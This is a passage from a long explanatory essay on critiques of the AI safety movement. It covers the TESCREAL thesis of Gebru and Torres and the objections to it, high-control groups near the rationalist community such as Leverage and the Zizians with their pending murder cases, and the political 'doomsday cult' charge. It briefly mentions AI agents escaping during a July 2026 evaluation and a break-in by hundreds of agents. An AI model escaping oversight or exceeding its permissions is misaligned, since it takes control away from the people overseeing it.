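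How much the episode should change anyone's mind depends on which views are being compared, as the factor of ten did in the invented example. Cegłowski suggested in 2016 that an AI might do little except persuade people to bring it brownies, and that view made a break-in by hundreds of agents very unlikely. Pinker thinks extinction is far-fetched, but he lists badly constrained agents among the real dangers. His view made the break-in about as likely as Alexander's did, so it gives little reason to prefer either man's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

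## The TESCREAL thesis that AI ambitions form one secular religion

Cegłowski judged believers in superintelligence by their resemblance to a cult, while Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres examined where the beliefs came from. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, they concluded that the people racing to build AGI, and many of those warning against it, inherited their hopes from eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. They had begun using the acronym about a year earlier.

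TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explained in a 2023 public conversation, published by Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that the word began as shorthand. Whenever their draft mentioned Nick Bostrom, they had to add that he was a transhumanist who had taken part in the extropian movement, expected the singularity, was close to the leading cosmist, ran an institute that shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation, and had helped found longtermism. Doing this for every other name would have made the paper unmanageable.

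Gebru had wanted to write about eugenic thinking in the AGI movement and expected to find an indirect link. She changed her mind when she read the first book about AGI, which the computer scientist Ben Goertzel co-edited in 2007. Goertzel wanted "transhuman AGI", which would be more a successor to humanity than a tool for it. Gebru also felt that believers in AI risk were preventing her from doing her job, because by 2023 they were funding so much of her field. When she first heard the case for AI risk, more than a decade earlier, people in the field had laughed at such ideas.

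### Seven ideologies and one ancestor

In a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) says the paper's evidence comes from the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The history begins with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities and who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer or none. California sterilised people under such a programme from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used it as a model.

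Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. A second wave followed the arrival of genetic engineering, which seemed to offer improvement within a single generation and by personal choice. The biologist Julian Huxley links the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He thought humanity could go beyond improving its stock and transcend itself. The table below draws on Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which goes through the paper section by section.

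| Ideology | Beginning | Central idea | Evidence offered of a link to eugenics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 | Technology should carry people beyond human limits | Huxley's post in the British Eugenics Society |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with help from free markets | Messages from 1996 in which leading members ranked races by intelligence |
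| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world | Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, which includes "dysgenic pressures" |
| Cosmism (modern form) | 2010 | AIs and uploaded minds should spread through the universe and remake it | Goertzel's wish for "transhuman AGI" |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, above all about AI | A preoccupation with IQ, and approving citations of the race theorist Charles Murray |
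| Effective altruism | 2011 | Calculation shows how to do the most good | A trial system for scoring people that gave points only for an IQ above 120 |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | The far future matters more than almost anything now | Bostrom's remark that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

The evidence in the last column varies in strength. Huxley held office in a eugenics society, and the 1996 messages are plainly racist. "Dysgenic pressures" refers to the fear that less intelligent people have more children. That fear was a staple of eugenics, but in his paper Bostrom judged the process too slow to matter. His remark about a massacre is chilling, but it comes from counting future people, not from eugenics.

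### Founders, donors and two promises

The paper is stronger on personal and financial ties. Yudkowsky, an extropian in the 1990s, founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, in 2000. According to Globaia, he received more than $1.6 million for it from the investor Peter Thiel. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, won Thiel's backing after the 2010 Singularity Summit conference. One of them, Shane Legg, had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for Goertzel's book. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year.

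Together with Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky, these payments and meetings are good evidence that people who expected a singularity helped to start three of the companies now leading the race. They are weaker evidence about who keeps the race going. Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, and it had a commercial motive because it sells software. Some of the links are also weak. For example, the $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant that Globaia lists under xAI went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

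According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres concede that many people working on AGI don't hold these views, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race to build it. That claim depends mostly on what the founders and donors believe. Huxley's career is relevant only to the further claim that eugenics still shapes their goals.

Gebru and Torres describe utopia and apocalypse as two sides of the same coin, because the first gives a company a reason to build AGI and the second a reason to build it before somebody less careful does. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wrote of abolishing suffering through "paradise engineering". Kurzweil promised the end of illness, and Altman expected "unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out". Bostrom called doom the "default outcome" of a misaligned AGI but wanted an aligned one. Musk signed an open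 letter in 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and founded xAI three months later. The argument fits Musk and Anthropic well but fits Yudkowsky badly, because he wants nobody to build AGI.

### A machine with no defined purpose

Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers can't properly test a system unless it has a specific use, in which case ordinary methods work. AGI's builders don't even agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while the entrepreneur Peter Voss wants a computer that matches the thinking of a well-educated person. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build tools for defined tasks instead, such as detecting a crop disease or translating a particular language.

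In earlier work from 2018, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers could measure these error rates because the programs had a single, defined task. Meta, by contrast, advertised its Galactica model for summarising academic papers, solving maths problems "and more". Users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and the company withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

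Someone could reject the whole history going back to Galton and still think it reckless to release a machine that nobody can fully test. Testers do check general models for particular dangers, such as skill at breaking into computers, without listing every possible use. That partially answers Gebru and Torres, but the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 happened during an evaluation, which suggests that testing a general system can itself go wrong. By contrast, the face recognition and hiring programs that Thelot complained about all had a defined purpose, which made their failures easier to measure but did not prevent them.

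### Doomers and accelerationists as sects

Gebru and Torres list resemblance to religion as just one of four properties shared by all seven ideologies, but Torres has emphasized it much more elsewhere. Torres told Religion News Service that the ideologies offer the prospect of immortality, a paradise without suffering, and a heaven in outer space once people settle there. Anyone who dies too early can have their body frozen in the hope of resurrection. Torres also compares the singularity to the Rapture, when some evangelicals expect Christ to carry the faithful up to heaven, and visions of an AI apocalypse to the final judgment.

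Some of these parallels are close. People pay to have their bodies frozen, and Goertzel's 2010 manifesto, which *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes, promised an "indefinite mind lifespan" to people who leave their biological bodies for a computer. The parallel with judgment is weaker. In Christian teaching a judge separates the saved from the damned, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario the machine kills everyone, including those who predicted it.

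Torres treats accelerationists and doomers as members of one religion, although they are bitter opponents. Torres told Truthdig that both groups want the same future, in which people become digital, colonise space and live forever, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's judgement that the visions of effective accelerationists and effective altruists are "more or less identical". Effective accelerationism has no letter in the acronym, but Torres counts it as part of the bundle and regards the quarrel as a family dispute.

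Yudkowsky's history supports this reading. In 2000 he wrote that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. His estimate of the danger later changed more than his hope for life beyond human limits did. The reading works less well for someone who shares his forecast but not that hope, and who fears AI because they like human life roughly as it is.

Torres reached these views as a former transhumanist, having found that the movement filled "a religion-shaped hole" after they left evangelical Christianity. By the early 2010s they were writing about AI and the future of civilisation alongside prominent transhumanists. Their account is persuasive partly because they are admitting their own mistake, and it is good evidence of how transhumanism felt to one former evangelical. But someone who has moved from one belief to the other is unusually likely to notice what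 they share, and a colleague who grew up without religion may have become a transhumanist for different reasons. Torres also said that, as a member, they had been a bit oblivious to racist and ableist attitudes that they later found throughout the community. For the eugenic part of the thesis, Torres therefore relies on documents rather than personal experience.

### Becker's salvation and Epstein's agnosticism

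Two books make related arguments but put less weight on ancestry. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, describes an "ideology of technological salvation". It reduces every problem to a technical one, serves the financial interests of the people who preach it, and promises escape from every limit, including death. Becker spends much of the book examining whether these promises could come true. He argues, for example, that radiation and toxic soil make Mars a hopeless refuge for civilisation. Someone who disagrees can use physics to dispute that claim, but it is hard to know what would rebut the charge of being religious.

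In *Tech Agnostic* (2024), Greg Epstein describes technology in general as a religion, counts checking one's phone among its rituals, and calls for a reformation. He told Religion News Service that the AI camps are "sects or denominations", each so sure of itself that it thinks its view justifies almost anything. Because Epstein's religion includes nearly everyone who owns a phone, it is much harder to say what would count as evidence against his thesis than against Torres's, which identifies founders, texts and a membership that people can argue about.

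### Objections to the bundle

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, starts by granting that the term is useful, because outsiders need a name for assumptions that opponents share. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both take voting and free speech for granted, and might want a word for that. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who hardly agree on anything, both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars.

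Brennan, who has also investigated controlling groups among rationalists, objects that Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for beliefs that everyone in it holds. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. The disagreement over extinction also matters too much to ignore. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has reason to want a law against it, while someone who expects AI to resemble the internet has reason to oppose that law, so a label covering both can't be used to predict which policy a person will support. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) draws a similar distinction between the general concept of AI safety and particular conceptions of it. On that account, the criticism of TESCREAL applies to one conception, which has its own ideas about AGI's place in history, but not to others.

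Brennan also rejects "religion" as a criticism, arguing that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If that makes a community religious, Brennan considers being religious a good thing.

Torres worries most that people will use calculations about the far future to justify sacrificing the living. Bostrom estimated that the universe could hold 10^58 digital people. If so, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would save 10^18 lives on average, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Torres also cites a puzzle in which Yudkowsky chose to let one person be tortured for 50 years rather than have an unfathomable number of people each get a speck in the eye.

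Brennan replies that moral philosophers always test principles on repellent cases, and that longtermist philosophers treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve. Brennan argues that nobody has rebuilt their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI. The people who work on the problem think dangerous AI is likely and coming soon, so they mainly disagree with Torres about facts. Brennan seems right about why most of them do the work, but anyone who came to think the danger remote could still use an argument from tiny probabilities to justify carrying on. Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's conclusions, and that the danger in their thinking comes from doing so.

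Torres has answered that even the best outcome of the AGI race would sideline and eliminate our species. Brennan finds this absurd as a description of Yudkowsky, "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have met. Underlying the disagreement is an old question about personal identity, whether a computer copy of someone's mind, with all their memories, is still that person. If it is, uploading everybody could save them from death, but otherwise it could be a way of killing them. The history of eugenics and comparisons with Christianity don't help to answer this question.

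Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the thesis is highly polemical and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. That history includes work that someone could pursue without wanting to live forever. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the first artificial neural networks in 1943 in an attempt to understand the brain. The 1955 proposal that launched the field of AI, written two years before Huxley popularised "transhumanism", already expressed the hope of building machines capable of the most advanced human thought. The American military paid for much of the research that followed.

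Lazar also blamed the lack of serious scholarly engagement on Gebru and Torres, who he said use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the term is relatively new and increasingly used. Torres also said that polemic is in the eye of the beholder, and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and often racist. The first reply shows that the term is popular and the second explains its tone, but neither addresses the missing history.

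James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to the thesis from the political left. Their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, which preceded the finished paper, accused critics of turning a complicated set of philosophies into a single toxic thing with a cabal of Silicon Valley elites behind it. They want the left to correct the flaws of these philosophies and develop its own futurism. They made the same case in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). Hughes is himself a transhumanist, which counters any claim that transhumanism belongs to libertarian billionaires.

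The paper names people and payments, most of which were public, and its argument doesn't depend on a secret plan, so "conspiracy theory" is too strong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did belong to several of these movements. The charge is closer to fair when Torres describes TESCREAL as a movement with one ultimate goal, because overlapping membership doesn't give people a common purpose. In Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, a writer from Aberdeenshire compares treating TESCREAL as one movement to the Scottish joke that everyone from Aberdeen is mean with money.

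### What would show that eugenics shapes present aims

Even if the family tree is entirely accurate, more evidence is needed to show that eugenics affects what AI companies do today. Galton, who introduced correlation, and Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, were all eugenicists, but a hospital that uses their methods to compare two drugs isn't practising eugenics. The origin matters only if some eugenic aim or assumption has survived and is changing people's decisions.

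The best candidate is the idea that intelligence is a single quantity by which one can rank people and their worth. One example is the scoring system in the table, which the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. According to Globaia, people working on poverty or climate change scored low and people working on AI scored highest. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. But the book's central argument breaks with eugenics on an important point. Eugenicists tended to assume that clever people were better people, and Bostrom rejected that assumption when he defended the orthogonality thesis.

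DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no obvious link to the extropians, also says it is pursuing AGI, and it builds the same kind of model as companies that have such links. This suggests that the TESCREAL bundle no longer determines the goal. Competition, money and curiosity now seem enough to keep the race going, although people from the bundle may have been necessary to start it.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation of this kind. It analyses essays, including one by Altman, that present AGI as the natural next step in human history, and argues that this hides choices made by particular firms with particular investors. Altman's essay moves from people learning to melt sand to intelligent machines as if nobody had made any decisions in between. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) studied 14 texts by AI executives and others in their circle, and found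 that ten combined near-utopian hopes with a belief that technology drives progress. Gebru and Torres's thesis would predict that result, but so would the assumption that the texts are ordinary sales promotion.

Internal records would be better evidence than another history of where the ideas came from. They might show that a company hired by IQ, or that someone justified neglecting a language by ranking the people who speak it. The paper does describe a roughly similar harm. Investors walked away from Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although large models do badly in those languages. But the investors' faith in general-purpose machines explains their mistake well enough, and so far there is no sign that they were ranking anybody.

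*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the genealogical method to Gebru and Torres themselves. It traces their rhetoric to Christian theology and political argument of the early and middle twentieth century, particularly debates about whether people can build God's kingdom on earth before Christ returns. Tracing these origins does not settle whether Gebru and Torres are right.

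### The term in 2025 and 2026

The word has spread well beyond its authors. When the paper appeared, the journalist David Morris called it an invaluable map in *What is TESCREALism?* and used it to interpret the collapse of FTX. The word also features in the documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, and as of May 2026 Torres had an entry on it forthcoming in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia that links the bundle to all the leading AI companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts the thesis, including the comparison to Christianity's utopia and apocalypse, and adds that the "humanity" AI safety promises to save leaves out Black and marginalised people. Readers can examine this claim about who benefits without deciding who influenced Huxley.

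Others use the term "TESCREAL" to explain away what insiders say. In *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, Wallens (2026) applies it to the extinction warnings that executives and former employees gave that autumn, and asks why companies that foresee disaster don't simply shut their systems down. That is a good question for a chief executive but a poor one for Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic. Wallens also defines extropianism as the belief that cloning is the best way to improve humanity, a definition that members of the Extropy Institute would not have recognized.

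## Controlling groups around the rationalist community as evidence for the word "cult"

People who call the AI safety movement a cult usually mean that it reminds them of one. A few small groups around the rationalist community fit the word far more literally. Prosecutors have charged members of one group with murder, and factions inside another fought each other with occult rituals. A more neutral term than "cult" is "high-control group", meaning a group that governs its members' beliefs, relationships and daily life.

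Much of what outsiders know about life in these groups comes from Ozy Brennan, the rationalist writer who criticised the TESCREAL thesis. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups, and others who remembered the community's early years, for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) in the magazine Asterisk. The interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of their child's best friend. Because of these ties, people who distrust journalists spoke frankly, but Brennan was not a detached observer and ten acquaintances are not a representative sample. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups seem to have harmed nobody.

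### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded in 2011, tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its "Connection Theory" was supposed to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. Researchers drew charts of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. People then tried to live by the results. Brennan writes that someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if the report reflected momentary irritation.

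When the theory proved incomplete, researchers turned to bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and called these processes demons. The word was a metaphor at first, but many researchers gradually began to take the occult literally. In some research groups, people had to work around others' beliefs about magic even to decide whose turn it was to fetch the groceries.

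Brennan's interviewees described colleagues harming one another, and did not blame any one leader. A trainer might break a colleague down in a six-hour session, then lie awake with panic attacks caused by a session she had undergone herself. The researchers lived together, mostly dated one another, and relied on Leverage for meals, transport and help in a crisis. Research groups kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones couldn't check the others.

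Another former member, Zoe Curzi, published a long account of psychological harm at Leverage in 2021. These accounts are allegations and recollections, not court findings. They also vary, because groups with practical projects, such as the one that developed the cryptocurrency Reserve, worked much better. They are good evidence that parts of Leverage became controlling, but weaker evidence about the organisation as a whole.

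### The Zizians and the criminal cases

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a loose group around Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who blogged as Ziz. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WTOP News, describes them as young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies having formed a cult.

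News reports usually link the group to six deaths. That total includes two members of the group. A landlord shot and killed Emma Borhanian during an attack on him, and a border agent shot and killed Felix Bauckholt. The table shows where the cases stood in late November 2026. It draws mainly on Associated Press reports and on HeadTopics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*, which lists the charges and pleas.

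| Event | Deaths | Defendants and charges | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a landlord, California, 2022 | Emma Borhanian | Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao: murder of Borhanian, attempted murder of the landlord, Curtis Lind | Not-guilty pleas; no trial yet |
| Shooting at a house, Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Rita and Richard Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko: murder, burglary and conspiracy | Charges filed in June 2026; she denies killing them |
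| Killing of the same landlord, California, January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder: murder | Not-guilty plea; no trial yet |
| Highway shootout, Vermont, January 2025 | Border agent David Maland, Felix Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut: murder of Maland | Not-guilty plea; prosecutors seek the death penalty |

Leatham and Dao face a murder charge over the death of a friend whom Lind shot, because California can hold attackers responsible for a death that their attack provokes. Andy Ngo, a conservative activist openly hostile to the group, reports in *Zizian Death Cult Murder Trial Delayed Again* that their trial is tentatively set for January 2027, after long disputes over whether they were mentally fit to stand trial.

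The Pennsylvania case depends on circumstantial evidence. The district attorney, Tanner Rouse, admitted in WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* that he had no "smoking gun". He cited text messages, a recording of someone outside the house saying "Mom", and shell casings from Zajko's yard in Vermont that matched those at the scene. He said she had accomplices, but he did not know who they were. In court filings, Zajko has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself.

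In the Vermont case, Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of why agents stopped the car. Agents said they were checking Bauckholt's visa, which a database wrongly listed as expired. According to the defence filing reported in NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), the agents already knew the visa was valid and had decided to detain the pair for "alien smuggling". This bears more on the agents' credibility than on who shot Maland. Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that a September hearing was the first in the case in over a year, and that the judge wanted to supervise the exchange of evidence herself.

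Even Ngo acknowledges, in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, that prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. That article and Fenton's (2026) *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* both report that she faces a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive, has pleaded not guilty, and will represent herself. On 24 November a judge refused to release her before trial, calling her a flight risk and a danger, according to Ngo's *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*. That ruling doesn't establish that she committed a crime or controlled anybody.

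Brennan attributes the violence to an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices. In this version, people should always escalate when threatened, because nobody bothers to threaten a person who is certain to retaliate. The policy works only if the other side knows about it and is deterred by it, and a police officer at a roadside stop is unlikely to know about it. Brennan concedes that any account of the Zizians is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview, but then says that their beliefs "unequivocally" explain attacks that the defendants deny.

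Brennan's reporting also makes it less clear that a leader was directing followers. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he killed Lind, he may have acted on ideas he found online, without anyone controlling his daily life. The group had also broken with the wider movement years before any of the deaths. In 2019, police arrested LaSota and three others who were protesting against the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, outside its retreat in California.

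### How the groups formed

Scholars of abusive groups often treat beliefs as less important than threats, isolation and lack of sleep. But most of Brennan's interviewees thought that isolation made matters worse and that the beliefs themselves caused much of the harm.

The trouble began with some newcomers wanting an authority to perfect them and give them a part in saving the world. They had read Yudkowsky's *Sequences*, the essays that brought the rationalist community together, which seem to promise that a person can learn to think better and so help decide humanity's future. Many were also poor, mentally ill or estranged from their families, which made it hard to leave a group that offered housing and friends. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew Zizians and people from Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists distrust conventional experts but that some then let less conventional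 ones think for them.

Rationalists also admire people who take ideas seriously, following a belief to its conclusion and acting on it. Doing so is risky when the argument is long. If a conclusion needs ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. Someone who finds every step convincing may still feel almost certain of the conclusion. Brennan therefore advises readers to trust long, abstract arguments less, especially when they conclude that it is acceptable to hurt someone, and suggests that the community adopt rules, such as a ban on murder, that no clever argument can override.

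High stakes can make almost any sacrifice look reasonable. Brent Dill, whom Brennan refers to as an alleged rapist, led a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus. He persuaded some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, looking after him would be worth almost any amount of their time and money. Belief in an approaching AI catastrophe can have a similar effect on people who want to help but can't get a job in AI safety. They may join any project presented as useful, or spend months trying to fix the personal failings that seem to keep them from saving the world.

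Isolation then removes the people who might object. When a follower complained about him, Dill would ask several others to speak to that person. If three thought he was wrong and one agreed with him, he sent the one who agreed. Leverage also isolated its researchers, though without planning to, because the shared housing that saved money left them with few outside friends.

Benton House, an early rationalist group house, had many of the same risks and turned out well. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed, believing that the future of the universe depended on him getting out of bed and learning to program. He recovered and now works as a programmer. Other residents recalled learning to drive, writing fiction and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. CFAR also worked on people's psychology, but it mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a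 time, and it dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

Brennan concludes that practical goals protect a group because its members can tell when they are failing to meet them, a check that people lack when they spend ten hours discussing one another's motives. The comparison is plausible but not conclusive, since steadier people may also be more likely to choose practical projects. Blume's case does show that fear of catastrophe, even combined with loneliness and unemployment, does not always lead to a controlling group.

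### Yudkowsky's two warnings

Yudkowsky had written about this danger in 2007, four years before Leverage existed. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", he argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless it constantly resists. He compared this to cooling a house, which warms up again once the air conditioning is off. In his view, ordinary human loyalty and hostility to outsiders are enough to cause the drift, even when the group's goal is noble and has no hidden flaw. He expected a group devoted to rationality to be no safer than any other.

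In "Cultish Countercultishness", written the same month, he objected to the question "Is this a cult?" He argued that cults and ordinary groups are not separate kinds of group, and that lists of cult characteristics often describe political parties and companies too. Newcomers who want reassurance, he wrote, should examine the group's claims and conduct instead. He also thought that fear of looking like a cult could stop people from agreeing even when they had good reason to.

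These essays are evidence that the community was aware of its own weaknesses. They also show that a warning achieves little by itself, since some rationalists later joined groups that went wrong in roughly the way the *Sequences* had described.

### From a few groups to thousands of people

A critic who wanted to show that the rationalist community produces an unusual number of controlling groups would need to compare the number per thousand members with the rate among similar people outside it, perhaps other young people in the San Francisco Bay Area who share houses and experiment with psychology. The critic would have to apply one definition to both populations and search equally hard in both. Brennan offers no such comparison. One of their interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about.

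Prosecutors have charged alleged Zizians with murder over five deaths, including Borhanian's. Whether that is more than the national homicide rate would predict depends on the size of the rationalist community. The United States has had roughly six homicides per 100,000 people a year, so one would expect about six killings over ten years in a community of 10,000 people, and about one in a community of 2,000. Both membership figures are invented, and nobody has an agreed list of members. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community* cites a count of about 1,100 full-time AI safety workers in 2025, but that leaves out the many readers and hangers-on from whom such groups drew their members.

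Neither calculation supports a firm conclusion. Educated people commit murder at a lower rate than the national average, so five murders would be more surprising than the first calculation suggests. But the five alleged murders all involve one small circle, so they are closer to a single event than to five independent ones. Anyone extending the count would also have to decide whether to include cases such as the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home.

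Even an unusually high rate of controlling groups would not make the whole movement a cult. If several fraternities at a university abuse new members, the university has a serious problem, but that does not make it a fraternity. A critic who calls the whole movement a cult needs evidence that the movement itself controls its members.

Most people can leave easily by no longer reading a website, but leaving is harder for someone in Berkeley whose employer, housemates and partner all belong to the same circle. A few large donors also fund much of the available work, so that person may have a lot to lose, as a minister who loses faith does. Still, people do leave, and some, like Torres, become prominent critics.

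Yudkowsky is the best candidate for a single authority. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, credits him with two decades of influence over some of the world's most powerful people. His influence is real but falls short of control, since he wants a ban on building superintelligence and many people who learned about the danger from him now work for companies that are trying to build it. Brennan adds that Yudkowsky has kept out of the community's organisations and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Deference is a more widespread problem, because many effective altruists adopt the opinions of more experienced ones.

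The movement often invites dissent. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews, asked people in the field what big mistakes the community had made and told them to avoid deferring to other people's opinions. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI, but FTX collapsed before the fund could pay. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest the next year and gave prizes to several sceptical essays. Donors who pay for criticism still decide which criticism is good, but high-control groups do not usually seek criticism publicly.

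### An inward-looking field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider movement better than the word "cult" does. It uses the sociological idea of an epistemic culture, the practices by which a community produces knowledge and decides what to accept as knowledge. The paper traces the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas, then examines four activities that develop and spread them: online community-building (through forums and career advice), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

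They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that AGI is near can persuade a student to seek career advice, and the adviser may recommend AI safety. The student then joins the forums and writes papers or forecasts that help recruit others. The notes to a podcast interview with Ahmed, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, describe a community propped up by an urgency it keeps reproducing.

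This process could preserve a mistake for a long time even if no one coerces anybody, because the people who check a claim often joined the field after accepting it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* raises a related concern that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities escaped some of academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and did not explore parallel ones in the same way, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than economics, which also has its own career networks, forecasts and prizes.

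### Duncan's path from a choir to a warning

Ian Duncan's essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) moves from controlling groups to warnings about AI. It begins with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his statement that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Duncan then says that readers can judge the warning realistically only if they understand the people making it.

He describes Secular Solstice, a rationalist winter ceremony that nearly five hundred people attended at a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. A choir of 28 sang, the chandeliers went dark one by one, and the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the audience that he didn't think humanity would make it. Arnold has described his role in the community as that of a "village priest". This is better evidence than a donation pledge for the claim that the community does some of what a religion does. It isn't evidence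 of control, since people can take part in such a ceremony and then go home.

Duncan next traces connections from that room to Harry Potter fan fiction, coercive workshops, a programme for breeding cleverer children, and a "splinter sect" whose members are linked to six deaths. Section titles such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles" add to the impression of a cult. Each item may be accurate, but a writer can connect almost anyone in a large and sociable community to somebody frightening. The connection between Coxon and the Zizians shows that they share a social world, but not that Coxon learned his views from them or that the choir shares their attitude to violence.

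Duncan has a stronger case when he asks who should oversee the people who want to oversee AI companies. A community that failed to stop abuse in its own houses has to explain why the public should trust it to oversee anything. Its members' record is relevant to how much power they should be given, but the behaviour of a landlord's tenants in California has no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control.

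The groups are indirect evidence about how reliable rationalist reasoning is. At Leverage, intelligent people who prized clear thinking ended up believing in demons, so intelligence and good intentions evidently aren't enough to prevent serious errors. Brennan observes that rationalists have been most clearly right about external events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and most badly wrong about their own minds, where they had little to test their beliefs against. Claims about the behavior of current AI systems are more like claims about external events, because outsiders can repeat the experiments. Predictions of extinction depend more on long arguments that nobody can test in advance, and Brennan's advice about such arguments applies to them too.

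## The "doomsday cult" charge in American politics, 2023 to 2026

Investors were calling the AI safety movement a cult before most Americans had heard of the Zizians. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen published an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. ChatGPT had been released about six months earlier, and hundreds of AI researchers and executives had just signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen said he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, 2023).

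### Baptists, bootleggers and a cult

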